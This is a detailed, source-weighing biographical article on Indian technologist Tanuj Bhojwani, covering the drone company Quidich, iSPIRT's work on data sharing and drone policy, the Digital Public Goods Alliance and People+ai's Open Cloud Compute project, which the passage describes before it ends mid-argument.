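# Tanuj Bhojwani: from iSPIRT volunteer to head of People+ai

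## Education, a drone company and venture investing

Tanuj Bhojwani is an Indian technologist and writer. He was one of three people who launched the drone company Quidich in 2014. He then worked in venture capital, and after that on public technology policy at iSPIRT, a volunteer-run Indian think tank on software products. He later became head of People+ai, an initiative of the non-profit EkStep Foundation that looks for uses of artificial intelligence for India's population.

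Much of that career concerns digital public infrastructure, the shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, on which governments and companies build services. The Gates Foundation's staff biography *Sanjay Jain* compares these systems to roads that carry everyone's traffic, laid on top of basic internet connectivity. Two famous Indian examples are Aadhaar and UPI, the Unified Payments Interface. Aadhaar is a 12-digit identity number that nearly every resident holds. The authority that issues it stores fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph with each number, so a bank can submit a customer's number and fingerprint to check whether they match. UPI moves money between accounts at different banks within seconds. The payer can use any of several competing apps and needs only the recipient's phone number or a short payment address.

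Nandan Nilekani is the person most closely tied to Aadhaar. He co-founded the software company Infosys in 1981, was its chief executive from 2002 to 2007, and left in 2009 to become the first chairman of the government authority that issues Aadhaar numbers. He also co-founded the EkStep Foundation and wrote a book with Bhojwani.

### Education

Bhojwani has a chemical engineering degree from IIT Bombay, one of India's most selective engineering colleges, and went on to the Young India Fellowship, a one-year liberal arts programme for graduates. Penguin India, his publisher, lists both in its author note, *Tanuj Bhojwani*, but gives no years. The only dates for the degree, 2007 to 2011, come from me.sh's *Tanuj Bhojwani*, a profile that software compiled from the web. This is weak evidence, but Indian engineering degrees normally take four years and no other source contradicts the dates.

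Ashoka University's founders ran the Young India Fellowship from 2011 to 2014 as a forerunner to the university. An early fellowship brochure names the University of Pennsylvania as academic partner. The founders opened the university only afterwards, as one of them recalls in the foreword to Ashoka University's *Ashoka Alumni* (2023), although Penguin India describes Bhojwani's fellowship as study at Ashoka. His two Quidich colleagues were in the fellowship's class of 2014, and he has recalled that all three were in postgraduate programmes that February, so he was probably in the same class.

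*‘Election Express’ flies high with Quidich’s aerial cams*, a piece from the 2014 election season on the trade site Indiantelevision.com, does not fit easily with this account. It reported that he had left an unnamed management consultancy for Quidich. Perhaps he worked there between 2011 and 2013 and the reporter left out the fellowship. Nothing else documents those two years.

### Quidich, from election rallies to mines

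Bhojwani's fullest account of Quidich is an undated interview in The Sunday Guardian, *How to train your drone*, which he gave as the company's chief technology officer. It probably dates from the autumn of 2015, because he talks about the Nepal earthquake of April 2015 and complains that a year has passed since a government memo of October 2014. He was promoting the company at the time, which may have coloured his claims about what its drones could do.

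Bhojwani said that he, Rahat Kulshreshtha and Gaurav Mehta got hold of some fairly new drones in February 2014 and began to experiment with video. Drones appealed to them because buying one cost about as much as hiring a helicopter for a shoot. Kulshreshtha, the chief executive, was a film-maker who had wanted a shot of a car from above for a music video. Mehta, a mechanical engineer, handled the business side.

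Their first big job came from Headlines Today, a news channel that toured the country by bus before the 2014 general election. Bhojwani remembered spending 40 days on the road, while Kulshreshtha says in the alumni book that it was 48, on a contract that began as a single day. They took two four-rotor drones and one with eight rotors, which could carry a professional camera for about 15 minutes and send live pictures to the ground. Bhojwani told Indiantelevision.com that the technology was "easy to grasp, but hard to master", and that it cost less than a fifth as much as the alternatives. A full day's shoot cost between 20,000 and 150,000 rupees.

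By the time of the interview, The Sunday Guardian credited Quidich with 180 projects in 120 cities and over 4,000 hours of flight. Bhojwani had lost interest in most of the film work, though the company still did it for clients who would pay for quality. He saw more revenue and harder problems in surveying for industry and government, and he had been building software and redesigning sensors for that work.

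Crop insurance was one example. Indian schemes have generally paid out when the measured yield of an area falls below a set level. Bhojwani said that each season the district collector, who heads the local administration, assigns a person to travel to remote fields, cut some of the crop and weigh it. The figures then take about eight months to process. Two seasons pass before any help arrives, so the farmer has to plant without it.

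Quidich wanted to photograph the fields instead. Leaves absorb red light for photosynthesis and reflect most near-infrared light, so a camera that records both can show how healthy a crop is. A common index is (NIR − red) / (NIR + red), where NIR and red are the shares of near-infrared and red light that the field reflects. A dense green crop scores close to 1, and bare soil scores slightly above 0. Bhojwani had outlined the infrared method in November 2014 in Business Standard's *Drones for all*, which misprinted his first name as "Tarun". He said satellites could do the same job, but would cost at least ten times as much and produce poorer pictures.

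In the later interview he went further and called such data "absolute", with no need for the people in the middle. That was an overstatement, because the pictures show how green a crop is, and someone still has to cut and weigh sample plots to work out how greenness converts into weight of grain for each crop and region. The pictures could reduce the number of plots and speed up the result. They would also leave a record for an insurer to check when a claim looks false, which was the other half of his case.

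Bhojwani used mining as an example. A mining company owes the state a royalty on what it digs up within its lease. According to Bhojwani, the state has little idea how much that is, and a miner can dig just outside the boundary, pay nothing, and ask the surveyor to ignore it. A drone could measure the mine from above.

He did not explain the calculation, but surveys of this kind follow a standard method. Software turns overlapping photographs into a map of heights. Subtracting a later map from an earlier one gives the drop in each grid square, and multiplying each drop by the square's area and adding the results gives the volume removed. The density of the ore converts volume into tonnes, and the royalty rate converts tonnes into rupees. Drawing the lease boundary on the same map shows any digging outside it. Bhojwani wanted the footage made public, so that bribing a surveyor would no longer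 be enough to hide what had been dug. He said that pilots and trials had proved the company's claims, but he named no client and gave no error rates.

After the earthquake in Nepal, news agencies asked Quidich to film the damage, and a team went with one of them. The company also offered its drones to India's National Disaster Management Authority. Bhojwani says the offer reached the right people too late, when foreigners were already leaving because of local hostility. The team instead volunteered with other organisations, bringing blankets, water and food to places outside Kathmandu and scouting from the air.

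A HuffPost India report from Kathmandu broadly supports Bhojwani's account. Kulshreshtha told its reporter that villagers in Sindhupalchowk, the worst-hit district, had asked for someone to check a settlement up a mountain that nobody had reached in five days. The drone got there in under five minutes, compared with more than three hours by road, and showed that about 80% of the houses had been flattened. Bhojwani said the team could then only tell others to send help. He says "we" throughout, but the report names only Kulshreshtha, so Bhojwani may not have been in Nepal himself.

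### The October notice

When Quidich began, India had no specific policy on civilian drones. The Caravan's *You can buy a drone in India, but is it legal?* (2014) reported in August that the company's contracts made the client responsible for obtaining permission. On 7 October, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), the country's aviation regulator, issued a short public notice, *Use of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV)/Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) for Civil Applications* (2014). It cited the lack of international standards, the heavy air traffic over Indian cities and the threat to security. Civil flights would need approval from the regulator, the defence and home ministries, and others. Until the regulator had written its rules, the notice barred any non-government agency, organisation or individual from launching a drone in civil airspace "for any purpose whatsoever".

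Bhojwani called this "the October memo" and described it more mildly, as a requirement that private operators get permission. The notice as written was a ban, and the defence minister, Manohar Parrikar, described it as one in a written answer to parliament that December, Lok Sabha's *Manufacturing of Drones* (2014). Even so, Quidich streamed live pictures from the 2015 season of the Indian Premier League, the country's main cricket competition. According to SmartCEO's *Drone Technology*, the company collected no-objection certificates from several authorities for each project. Its marketing head, Vignesh Santhanam, recalled in SP Jain Global's *Quidich at the IPL 2018* (2018) that each certificate came with a condition that some other ministry agree first. Bhojwani's version therefore fairly describes how officials applied the notice, though not its wording.

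The regulator had barred only non-government operators from flying drones, so Quidich approached public-sector bodies as clients for its farm project. Bhojwani said officials would not confirm in writing that a government body could fly with permission. The permissions never came through, and the project stopped. Bhojwani filed requests under India's right-to-information law and got answers that he considered worse than useless.

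He still wanted drones to be regulated. An operator had crashed one at a wedding and hurt a frail old woman, and the property site Housing.com had crashed two, in Chennai and Mumbai. Large shops in New Delhi were selling drones as toys. He argued that the notice stopped people who obey rules and were trying to do something useful, but did little about everyone else. He also thought the officials in charge were slow and lacked the expertise they needed, and that a government asking companies to "Make in India" should not block technology that could solve Indian problems. This is his first documented view on technology policy, and he returned to drone rules at iSPIRT.

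Bhojwani had a financial interest in the question, but R. Shashank Reddy, an analyst at the think tank Carnegie India, came to much the same conclusion from outside the industry. In *Civilian Drones in India*, Reddy (2016) called the notice a knee-jerk reaction that had left companies free to make drones in India but not to fly them, and wrote that new funding had dried up. The delays also support Bhojwani's view. In November 2014 the civil aviation ministry was promising a policy within two months, but in March 2015 the regulator was still working on interim guidelines (Business Standard, 2015). It published a draft in April 2016, which Reddy thought was badly written and aimed more at restricting drones than at enabling them. Its rules took effect only on 1 December 2018 (Conventus Law, 2018).

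Bhojwani had warned in the interview that if the company saw no solution in India, it would "happily take all our work" elsewhere. Quidich stayed in India. Bhojwani left the company in November 2015, if me.sh is right. No source gives his reasons for leaving.

### Who founded Quidich

Later accounts of the company leave Bhojwani out. About nine months after his reported departure, HuffPost India (2016) named Mehta and Kulshreshtha as the founders. SmartCEO and Ashoka University's alumni book, *Innovating Impact*, also name only those two. In the book, Kulshreshtha traces the company to a fellowship class project that he and his roommate, Gaurav, turned into a drone service.

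The 2014 coverage is better evidence of who was there at the beginning, because it was written before the company had a history that anyone could revise. That spring, Indiantelevision.com described Quidich as three young men, with Bhojwani as technical head, and quoted him more than either of the others. It did not call him a founder, and in the interview he says he was there when the company began but does not quite call himself one. Kulshreshtha and Mehta may have had the idea and registered the business, with Bhojwani joining within weeks to make the machines work. None of these articles cites the company's registration papers, which would list its first directors. The evidence supports calling him a member of the founding team, but not a founder.

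Most of the reported dates could fit a single history, with a class project in 2013, a launch that December (Indiantelevision.com's date), first experiments with new drones in February 2014 and a first large contract that spring. The founding year depends on which event one counts. The alumni book's reference to covering the "2013 elections" looks like a mistake for 2014. London Tech Week's speaker biography, *Gaurav Mehta*, gives 2015, which cannot be right because reporters were writing about the company a year earlier.

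### The Bharat Innovation Fund

No source covers the eighteen months after November 2015. The me.sh page, again the only source, next lists Bhojwani as an investment professional at the Bharat Innovation Fund from May 2017 to July 2018. Penguin India's note that he had been "a VC and an entrepreneur" is consistent with this, but it does not name the fund or the years.

The fund grew out of the start-up incubator at the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad. Its managers wanted to raise $100 million for young companies built on new technology or intellectual property, in fields such as financial technology, agriculture and renewable energy. They planned to invest between $500,000 and $2.5 million in each, according to Global University Venturing's *The rest of the 100 (in alphabetical order)*. On 19 July 2018 they announced a first close, the point at which a fund has enough signed commitments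 to start investing. They had about $50 million, according to The Economic Times' *IIM-A’s deep-tech focussed Bharat Innovation Fund makes first close of $100 million* (2018), and the backers included Philips and a state-owned development bank.

Bhojwani reportedly left that month. If the dates are right, he was there while the partners were still raising money. No source connects him with any particular investment.

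One of those partners was Sanjay Jain, who had been chief product manager at the Aadhaar authority and had helped create India Stack, the set of public software interfaces for identity, payments and data sharing. Co-Develop's *Sanjay Jain* also lists him as a fellow of iSPIRT. Bhojwani became a fellow there in July 2018, according to me.sh. Jain may well have been his link to iSPIRT, though neither man has said so on record.

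## Volunteer and fellow at iSPIRT, and the Digital Public Goods Alliance board

The Indian Software Product Industry Round Table (iSPIRT) grew out of a volunteer movement that began around 2009. It officially launched in 2013. Its founders wanted Indian programmers to build their own products, not only carry out outsourced projects. Sharad Sharma, one of four co-founders, is its most visible figure. ThePrint's *‘All about helping Rajni’*, an undated profile that relies heavily on members' accounts, put the membership at about 180.

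Rajni is iSPIRT's name for a vegetable seller, based on a woman its members met in 2014. She borrows from a moneylender each morning and repays the loan that evening at a very high interest rate. A bank would spend about 1,500 rupees on paperwork to lend her 500, so it doesn't offer her a loan. India Stack is meant to cut that cost. Its free software interfaces let a lender check a customer's identity against Aadhaar, obtain a legally valid digital signature, fetch documents from an online locker and move money over UPI. A "consent" layer also lets customers send a lender their records from other institutions. At the time of ThePrint's report, small tax-paying businesses could already get short-term loans online this way, but Rajni could not.

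### Influence without office

iSPIRT runs none of these systems itself. A separate body, the National Payments Corporation of India, operates UPI. According to ThePrint, volunteers sketch a solution and promote it at events and in the press, then find banks and start-ups willing to build a trial version at their own expense. Meanwhile they take the idea to government agencies, and officials who like it win over other ministries and see the approvals through. Personal ties help. Jain and Pramod Varma both worked on Aadhaar under Nilekani before volunteering, and Sharma sits on a start-up advisory council and a committee of the securities regulator, according to ORF, a Delhi think tank.

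iSPIRT's work on data sharing is an example of the method. In August 2017 Nilekani, Jain and Sharma were on the programme of Carnegie India's Bangalore seminar *Who Owns Personal Data* (2017). That November iSPIRT responded to a consultation by the telecom regulator with *TRAI Consultation Paper on Privacy, Security and Ownership of the Data* (2017), which proposed that subscribers get machine-readable copies of their call records, bills and browsing history, and share them through licensed intermediaries. The regulator issued its recommendations in July 2018, and iSPIRT's *Announcing Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture (DEPA) Workshop On 18th May* (2019) lists them as an adoption of iSPIRT's approach.

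NITI Aayog, the government's think tank, took up the same design in its *DEPA Executive Summary* (2020). Nordhaug (2020), in *Series Part 1*, linked to NITI Aayog's longer paper on the subject and described it as "prepared by iSPIRT". If that is right, volunteers wrote a policy paper that the government published under its own name.

Critics object to this closeness and to the purposes it has served. ThePrint reports that some think iSPIRT invented uses for Aadhaar and ruined people's privacy for profit. Ranganathan (2023), in *The Economy (and Regulatory Practice) That Biometrics Inspires*, criticises parliament for passing the Aadhaar law in 2016 with negligible debate, and treats it as part of a wider economic project. An essay in Phenomenal World (2025) likewise argues that systems built for the state's internal use now serve commercial interests. These last two criticisms concern the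 whole programme, of which iSPIRT is one part.

In 2017 Kiran Jonnalagadda, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, accused Sharma of using an anonymous Twitter account to harass him for speaking about Aadhaar's privacy risks. Sharma apologised and published draft principles for answering critics, which included a ban on trolling and anonymity.

iSPIRT's answer to the charge of profit is mostly about money. It spends 3 to 4 million rupees a month, which comes from individuals and companies, and refuses funds from governments, foreign NGOs, venture capitalists and multinationals. Volunteers who lobby may not invest in or advise start-ups that stand to gain. Sharma's example was Jain, who he said does no government advocacy on financial inclusion now that he is a venture investor. Yet iSPIRT named Jain as the contact for its *Official Response to Union Budget 2019*, which covers digital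 payments and credit for small firms, even though he was by then a partner at the Bharat Innovation Fund. Commenting on a budget in public is milder than lobbying a ministry, so this may be within the rule, but only just.

None of this deals with accountability. Voters cannot remove a volunteer, and an unnamed member told ThePrint that iSPIRT had come this far "by keeping a low profile".

### Two titles for one job

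Me.sh lists Bhojwani as an iSPIRT fellow from July 2018 to July 2022. An international body called him a volunteer in January 2022, while Founding Fuel called him a fellow in an *About the author* note from around the same time. Both descriptions can be right, because iSPIRT calls all its members volunteers, including those it pays. Most are part-time, but about ten "volunteers-in-residence" receive a living wage, capped at their previous salary or 3.6 million rupees, whichever is lower.

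Colleagues also held both titles. Money20/20 Asia's *Nikhil Kumar* lists Kumar as both a volunteer and a full-time fellow. Praveen Hari, who worked on small-business credit and names Bhojwani among his colleagues, recalled on the iSPIRT blog that Sharma had offered him a "2-year MBA" with a small stipend. Bhojwani probably had similar terms, though no source gives his pay.

He may have begun volunteering before the fellowship. The oldest of his four signed posts on the iSPIRT blog comes before a call for volunteers that cites the group's 2017 annual letter. That would date his post to 2017 or early 2018, when he was reportedly still at the Bharat Innovation Fund.

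His last signed post, *When one door closes…*, gives a sense of the work through his interview with two colleagues about ePass, a tool for issuing digital travel permits during India's first Covid lockdown in March 2020. The volunteers, most of whom had never met, built it for the state of Karnataka in under four days, sleeping in two-hour shifts. Karnataka then chose someone else's system, and the volunteers published the code for anyone to use. Nothing in the interview suggests that Bhojwani worked on the tool himself.

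### Identity and payments

Founding Fuel's note lists his fields as digital identity, payments, data protection and drones. The evidence for the first two is thin.

He explained eKYC (electronic "know your customer"), an identity system that others had already built. In his first post, he wrote that Indians used to prove their identity with signed photocopies, which thieves reused for fraud. With eKYC, the Aadhaar authority instead confirms the customer's identity and, with the customer's consent, sends the bank an encrypted, digitally signed record.

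In 2018 the Supreme Court cut back section 57 of the Aadhaar Act, which had let private companies rely on the Aadhaar number under a contract. This raised the question of which companies could still use it. Jain argued for iSPIRT that companies could still accept the number where a law backed the purpose and the customer offered it freely. Bhojwani's name does not appear on that argument.

Sharma says iSPIRT conceived the payments system UPI because card companies wanted about 1% of every repayment, which would only have moved the moneylender's cut to a multinational. UPI was running by 2016, too early for Bhojwani to have had a documented part in it. Kumar was the fellow who worked on getting banks and start-ups to use it.

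iSPIRT thanked Bhojwani and eight other volunteers in its response to the 2019 Budget. It welcomed a tax on large cash withdrawals and a rule that bigger firms accept digital payments without charges, but objected that neither gave people a real fiscal incentive to pay digitally. The acknowledgement does not show which parts of the response, if any, Bhojwani wrote.

### Data protection

His most substantial piece of writing at iSPIRT is that first post, *The best way forward for Privacy is to open up your data*. It sets out the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), iSPIRT's design for the consent layer. Bhojwani's premise was that everyone whose identifier appears in a data set co-owns it. He concluded that people have a right to get a machine-readable copy of their data from whoever holds it, and a right to pass it on to any other company.

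The design records consent in a digital file called a "consent artefact". Suppose a shopkeeper wants a loan and her account is at another bank. She digitally signs the file, which specifies the parties, the data, the period, and whether the lender may store the data or share it further. The lender presents the file to her bank, and the bank releases the data the consent covers. The system logs every change to the consent and notifies everyone involved. India's central bank had already created a class of licensed company, the account aggregator, to handle such requests, and the law forbids these companies to store or sell the data. The network went live in September 2021 at an online event that iSPIRT hosted, according to Padmanabhan's *The evolution of a digital evangelist* (2021).

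Siddharth Shetty, another fellow, led the DEPA work. Bhojwani's role was to explain it. iSPIRT included his post on the reading list for Shetty's 2019 workshop, along with several articles by Nilekani.

Bhojwani wrote that a lender need never see a bank statement, because it could ask the bank "Is income > x?" and get a yes or no. He called this a differential privacy measure, but that term means adding random noise to answers so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. Exact answers lack that protection, so a lender could work out someone's income by asking repeatedly. Each well-chosen question halves the possible range, so 20 questions are enough to find any income up to about a million rupees (2²⁰ is 1,048,576) to the nearest rupee. The log would record all 20 questions, but someone would have to read it for that to help.

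Bargaining power is a harder problem. Bhojwani rightly called "take it or leave it" consent a meaningless choice, but a lender can turn away anyone who won't share their data, however detailed the consent file is. In its own submission to the telecom regulator, iSPIRT proposed letting companies refuse service in that case if the data they asked for was proportionate to the service. In comments on the draft data protection bill of 2018, four other volunteers admitted that desperate people "will often sign over almost anything". They wanted complaints about companies made public so that researchers and campaigners could spot abuses that no single borrower would see.

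Bhojwani also set aside the question of what data companies may collect, which he said needed legal clarity before anyone could build tools for it. DEPA as he described it could help a shopkeeper get credit, but as a privacy plan it did not address data collection, which worries most critics of Aadhaar.

### Drones

Drones were the one field where he had run into the rules himself, at Quidich. The aviation regulator announced its first full drone rules on 27 August 2018, along with Digital Sky, a government platform that would issue permissions automatically.

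Bhojwani described how Digital Sky would work in *Policy Hacks On India's Digital Sky Initiative 1.0*. Every drone above the smallest class gets an identity number and a private cryptographic key. To fly, the operator sends the platform the area, the time and the pilot's number, signed with the drone's key. The platform returns a permission file with the regulator's signature. Under the "No Permission, No Takeoff" rule, software on the drone checks the signature and compares the file with the planned flight, and the motors will not start if they don't match. Permission would be immediate in green zones and require officials' approval in amber zones, while red zones such as airports would be closed. A pilot could download the file in advance for places with no signal.

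Bhojwani called Digital Sky "a global first". On 4 December 2018, three days after the drone rules took effect, he explained the takeoff rule to a round table in Bengaluru. CASI, a University of Pennsylvania centre that studies India, considered the platform the main innovation in the rules but noted that they still banned drone deliveries. Bhojwani defended the ban as a first phase.

Three years later he was one of eight key authors of a much bleaker paper, *iSPIRT’s Official Response to the Draft Drone Rules 2021*, which describes an industry in crisis. According to the paper, nobody could comply with the existing rules, so people bought illegally imported drones, which were cheaper, faster and easier to get. The new draft cut paperwork but still required airworthiness certificates for which no standards existed. iSPIRT wanted the government to drop that requirement until there were standards,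 and to leave insurance and training to the market for the time being.

Bhojwani had made much the same complaint about the 2014 notice, but he had not given up on the platform. In its paper, iSPIRT asked the government to bring back "No Permission, No Takeoff" within six months and create a dedicated body to run Digital Sky. It also wanted technical limits on officials' access to flight data, free import of parts, and disincentives for importing finished drones. By May 2022 the government had gone further and banned foreign drones, as Thakur mentions in *NavIC Grand Challenge Launched by Shri Piyush Goyal, Union minister*. No source connects the ban with iSPIRT's paper.

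### The Digital Public Goods Alliance

A digital public good is open-source software, open data or open content that anyone may reuse and that serves development goals. iSPIRT, Norway, Sierra Leone and UNICEF founded the Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) to find and promote such goods, after a UN panel recommended the idea in June 2019. At first the founders governed it through an interim strategy group.

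In 2021 the alliance decided to replace that group with a larger governing board, which took over on 1 January 2022. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPGA Welcomes Governance Board* (2022) lists six members: iSPIRT, UNICEF, the Norwegian and Sierra Leonean agencies from the interim group, and two newcomers, Germany's development ministry and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). iSPIRT was the only member outside government and the UN, and it sent two volunteers, Bhojwani and Arun Sukumar.

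Sukumar is a lawyer who had led the Observer Research Foundation's cyber policy work and was by then a researcher at Leiden University. He had also written a history of technology in India. In an April 2020 essay, he argued that the country should stop celebrating cheap, small-scale inventions and build shared digital platforms where many people could earn a living. His example was a single system to deliver loans and grants to small firms after the lockdown.

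A later biography of Bhojwani on the website of the electronic-governance conference ICEGOV calls him a "founding and current" board member. He was on the governing board from its start, but the alliance is older than the board. The alliance's announcement does not name the members of the interim group, so it does not support calling him a founder of the alliance.

The same biography calls him a former iSPIRT fellow, so he kept the seat after the fellowship ended. The seat belonged to iSPIRT, and a volunteer could fill it. The alliance updated its announcement when Sierra Leone and UNICEF changed representatives later in 2022, but recorded no change for iSPIRT. A Me.sh profile written after he moved to People+ai in June 2023 still lists him on the board. The date he left is not established.

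According to me.sh, he was an independent consultant to UNDP from July 2022 to June 2023, between the fellowship and People+ai. The entry names no project, country or publication, and no stronger source supports it. The job is plausible because he already sat on the alliance's board with Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer. If the dates are right, he was working for one organisation on the board while representing another.

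## Head of People+ai at the EkStep Foundation

Bhojwani became head of People+ai in June 2023, according to me.sh. The IMF's magazine, a stronger source for the title, named him as head in December 2023, when it published *Unlocking India’s Potential with AI*, an article he wrote with Nilekani.

Nilekani founded the EkStep Foundation in 2015 with Rohini Nilekani and Shankar Maruwada. It first worked on basic reading and arithmetic for children, and now also works on digital public infrastructure and AI. Maruwada, the chief executive, was on Aadhaar's founding team and gave the scheme its name, according to Early Childhood Matters' *Shankar Maruwada*. Bhojwani already knew this circle, which included Pramod Varma, the iSPIRT volunteer who was EkStep's chief technology officer in 2024.

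No source gives a founding date for People+ai. The name seems to come from a broader EkStep slogan. According to People+ai's event page, Nilekani gave a talk on India's digital transformation titled "The People + Advantage" at an EkStep event called Building for Billions. His biography on that page mentions a January 2023 appointment, so the event took place later. Bhojwani may have founded People+ai or taken over something EkStep had already begun.

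He ran it with a very small staff and many volunteers. People+ai's *Volunteer Wiki* asks most of them for three to five hours a week over three to six months. Someone with an idea first writes a charter, and a "seedling council" reviews it. If the council approves, a working group of five to ten people builds a prototype and looks for early users. This is close to how iSPIRT works, but with the Nilekanis' backing.

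### "Future by design"

Bhojwani explained People+ai's purpose in an interview with The Hard Copy, *Tanuj Bhojwani, Head, people+ai, on India's AI Future*. The interview is undated but probably from 2024, since Me.sh lists it under 20 May and Bhojwani mentions a 2023 government report as a recent start. He was speaking for his employer, so the interview is good evidence of People+ai's aims but not of its results.

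He said People+ai looks for uses of AI that could reach a large part of India's population, helps build the infrastructure to run them, forms teams to work on specific problems, and publicises Indian work on AI.

Bhojwani started from the worries AI raises about jobs, monopolies and inequality. He argued that if people do nothing, they get a "future by default", in which technology shapes humanity. He wanted a "future by design", in which people decide what the technology is for, so he told founders to ask what should be done with AI before what can be done.

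He also told them that an AI business could not make money from attention, as social media does, and would have to earn it from transactions. His evidence was that even Google and ChatGPT charged $20 a month, but both also had free versions, so the price alone did not prove his point.

The same thinking runs through his four principles:

- Start from a problem that has been hard to solve, then see whether AI helps.
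- Collaborate, so that teams build on each other's work and don't duplicate it.
- Build digital public goods, including knowledge, tools and code, and share them freely.
- Make the future inclusive, equitable and responsible. Bhojwani said this went beyond the usual term "responsible AI", because he wanted people to consider second-order consequences and not only "high-level morality".

He called the destination "Adbhut India", whose initials spell AI. *Adbhut* is wonder, one of the nine emotions of classical Indian aesthetics.

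Bhojwani predicted that India would be the "AI use case capital of the world by 2030". He reasoned that India needs AI more than any Western country, has fewer old systems to replace, and has a young, connected population that took up Aadhaar and UPI quickly. Nilekani used the same phrase in May 2024, and in IANS's *India poised to lead next phase of AI revolution* (2026) he was still arguing that India should build applications at scale and leave the race for chips and large models to others. Neither man has said how to measure a use-case capital, so it may be unclear in 2030 whether the prediction has come true.

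Bhojwani said AI could be worth up to $500 billion to India's GDP by 2025, almost as much as agriculture, which he put at 10% of GDP. The 10% figure needs care because a project document he co-wrote in early 2024 puts agriculture and climate at 15 to 18%.

He was franker about the obstacles, saying that India lacked data, models suited to Indian conditions and cheap computing power, and that it needed more opportunities for deep AI research at home to avoid losing talent. He also thought the country had no clear AI policy yet. To help fill that gap, People+ai contributed the AI Promise, a self-declared pledge by developers and organisations that is meant to build trust with users. In BQ Prime's *Nandan Nilekani Says India To Be AI Use-Case Capital Of World*, Nilekani urged the industry to regulate itself in this way without waiting for the law, through something like the doctors' Hippocratic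 oath. The comparison makes the pledge sound stronger than it is, because a medical council can strike off a doctor, while Bhojwani mentioned nobody who would check whether a company had kept its promise.

People+ai's mascot, Adarsh Intelligence, was Bhojwani's answer to the way Western companies describe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He said the West was presenting "something bigger than ourselves that will run the world", and compared it with Nietzsche's *Übermensch*, or superman. He found such ideas inherently scary and too complex for most people. Adarsh is a helpful, playful child, modelled on the "Adarsh Balak" (ideal boy) posters that older Indians remember from moral science lessons.

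This argument is about presentation. Bhojwani did not say that AGI was impossible or that it would be safe. A friendlier character may make people more willing to try a chatbot, but it does not affect what companies are building.

Readers who commented under the interview raised the most direct objections. One asked why Adarsh had to be male, and why People+ai showed him filling in a form for a woman. Another expected mass job losses in a country without the West's safety nets. Bhojwani had partly addressed jobs when the interviewer asked about artists. He said the camera had killed portrait painting but created photographers, and that there are probably more photographers now than there ever were portrait painters. That may be true, but it does little for a painter who cannot become a photographer, and it does not answer the reader's point about safety nets.

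### Open Cloud Compute

Open Cloud Compute, People+ai's most ambitious project under Bhojwani, addressed the cost of computing power. It was meant to let many small data centres sell to the same customers through one network. Most companies that train or run AI models rent machines from a cloud provider. Bhojwani's team argued that a few providers held most of this market, and that limited access to affordable computing would slow the spread of AI in health, education and farming.

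The team circulated a concept paper in late 2023. *Mid-Q1CY24 update for [OCC]* (Rajagopalan, Bhojwani and Lall, 2024) then described the plan and what potential customers thought of it. *Open Cloud Compute*, People+ai's public files for the project, lists Swaroop Rajagopalan and Tanvi Lall, who was People+ai's director of strategy, as the two "anchors", or project leaders. Bhojwani helped write the update, but Rajagopalan and Lall seem to have run the work.

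The design was still a sketch. Suppose a start-up wants to run a model that reads X-rays. Under the plan, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. A small data centre lists its machines and prices on the network in a standard format.
2. An outside auditor checks the centre, which then receives a digitally signed certificate.
3. The start-up searches the network and compares offers from many centres, including ones it has never heard of.
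4. Its software checks the certificate against a public registry.
5. The start-up orders through a common interface, and the centre makes the machines available.

Each provider has its own software, so without a common interface the start-up's engineers would have to redo their set-up every time they changed provider. The team had in mind something like Beckn, an open set of message formats that lets a buyer's app deal with any seller's. The Fast Mode reported that Tecnotree, a telecoms software company, later joined to build a layer that would hide the differences between providers.

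Supporters called this a "UPI moment" for computing. The comparison fits finding a seller and placing an order, but data centres differ in their chips, speed, reliability and support, whereas a rupee is the same at every bank. The certificate would have to cover all of these differences for a buyer, which is much harder than confirming a payment.

The team found other problems through its own research. It surveyed leaders at 35 organisations and interviewed six software founders and an electronics manufacturer. The youngest start-ups typically had $300,000 to $400,000 in free credits from global cloud companies, enough for up to three years. They wanted ready-made services and did not want to manage servers. Indian providers offered fewer such services, and running a training cluster with an Indian provider could take three or four engineers.

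Growing companies were better prospects because their bills had become a problem, particularly the fees for moving data out of a big provider's cloud. A few had switched to Indian firms that charged no such fees. Several founders said they would consider a domestic provider but did not know which ones were credible, a problem a certified directory could solve.

Rajagopalan and colleagues therefore proposed to start small, with a Craigslist-style list of spare capacity and some guides to running open models on Indian clouds. In 2024 they aimed to take the network live and complete more than one transaction between an Indian provider and a customer. The working group had nine volunteers, five of them active.

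EkStep and People+ai launched the project on 7 May 2024 at an event in Bengaluru, also called Adbhut India. BloombergQuint's *Nilekani-Backed Open Cloud Compute Could Challenge Big Tech's Data Centre Raj* reported that Nilekani held a closed session with 24 organisations, four of them American (Oracle, AMD, Dell and IBM). The Indian ones included Tata Communications and Vigyanlabs, a small data centre operator in Mysore. Another BloombergQuint report, *UPI Moment For Compute, An Indian Fintech LLM, Sarvam's First Demo*, called the 24 a partner consortium. Neither report describes what the partners had committed to do. Lall and Varma spoke for the project in both.

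### The argument over small data centres

That September, *Micro is the new mega*, a People+ai paper by Mandi, Varadarajan and colleagues (2024), made the fullest case for the idea. Its seven writers included Lall and Rajagopalan but not Bhojwani. They defined a micro data centre as one that draws 25 to 300 kilowatts and occupies about 800 to 3,000 square feet, ideally in a smaller city and with its own renewable power. They counted about ten in India.

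Even that count was too high. RackBank, one of the operators on their list, has a capacity of 1 megawatt, over three times their limit. Jarvislabs.ai uses other companies' data centres, and PlanckDot builds containerised centres for others but owns none. Vigyanlabs, which has 300 kilowatts of capacity and rooftop solar panels, is the clearest example of what they had in mind, and much of their evidence comes from it.

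The network would need far more than the roughly ten sites it is starting from. The Fast Mode and Developing Telecoms' *Multi-company partnership aims to enhance Indian compute capability* both estimate about 10,000 micro data centres for India. Both were reporting Tecnotree's announcement, so they count as one source, and neither explains the calculation. Under the People+ai definition, 10,000 centres would draw between 250 and 3,000 megawatts. India's whole data centre industry had a projected capacity of 1,048 megawatts at the end of 2023, so the new centres would add between about a quarter of that capacity and nearly three times as much.

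The first argument against building this way is scale. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard choice for AI in 2024, can draw around 10 kilowatts, so the largest centre in the definition could power about 240 of these chips before allowing for cooling. Companies train the biggest models on many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results over very fast links, and scattered sites cannot exchange results that quickly. Large operators also spread the cost of staff, security and software over many more customers.

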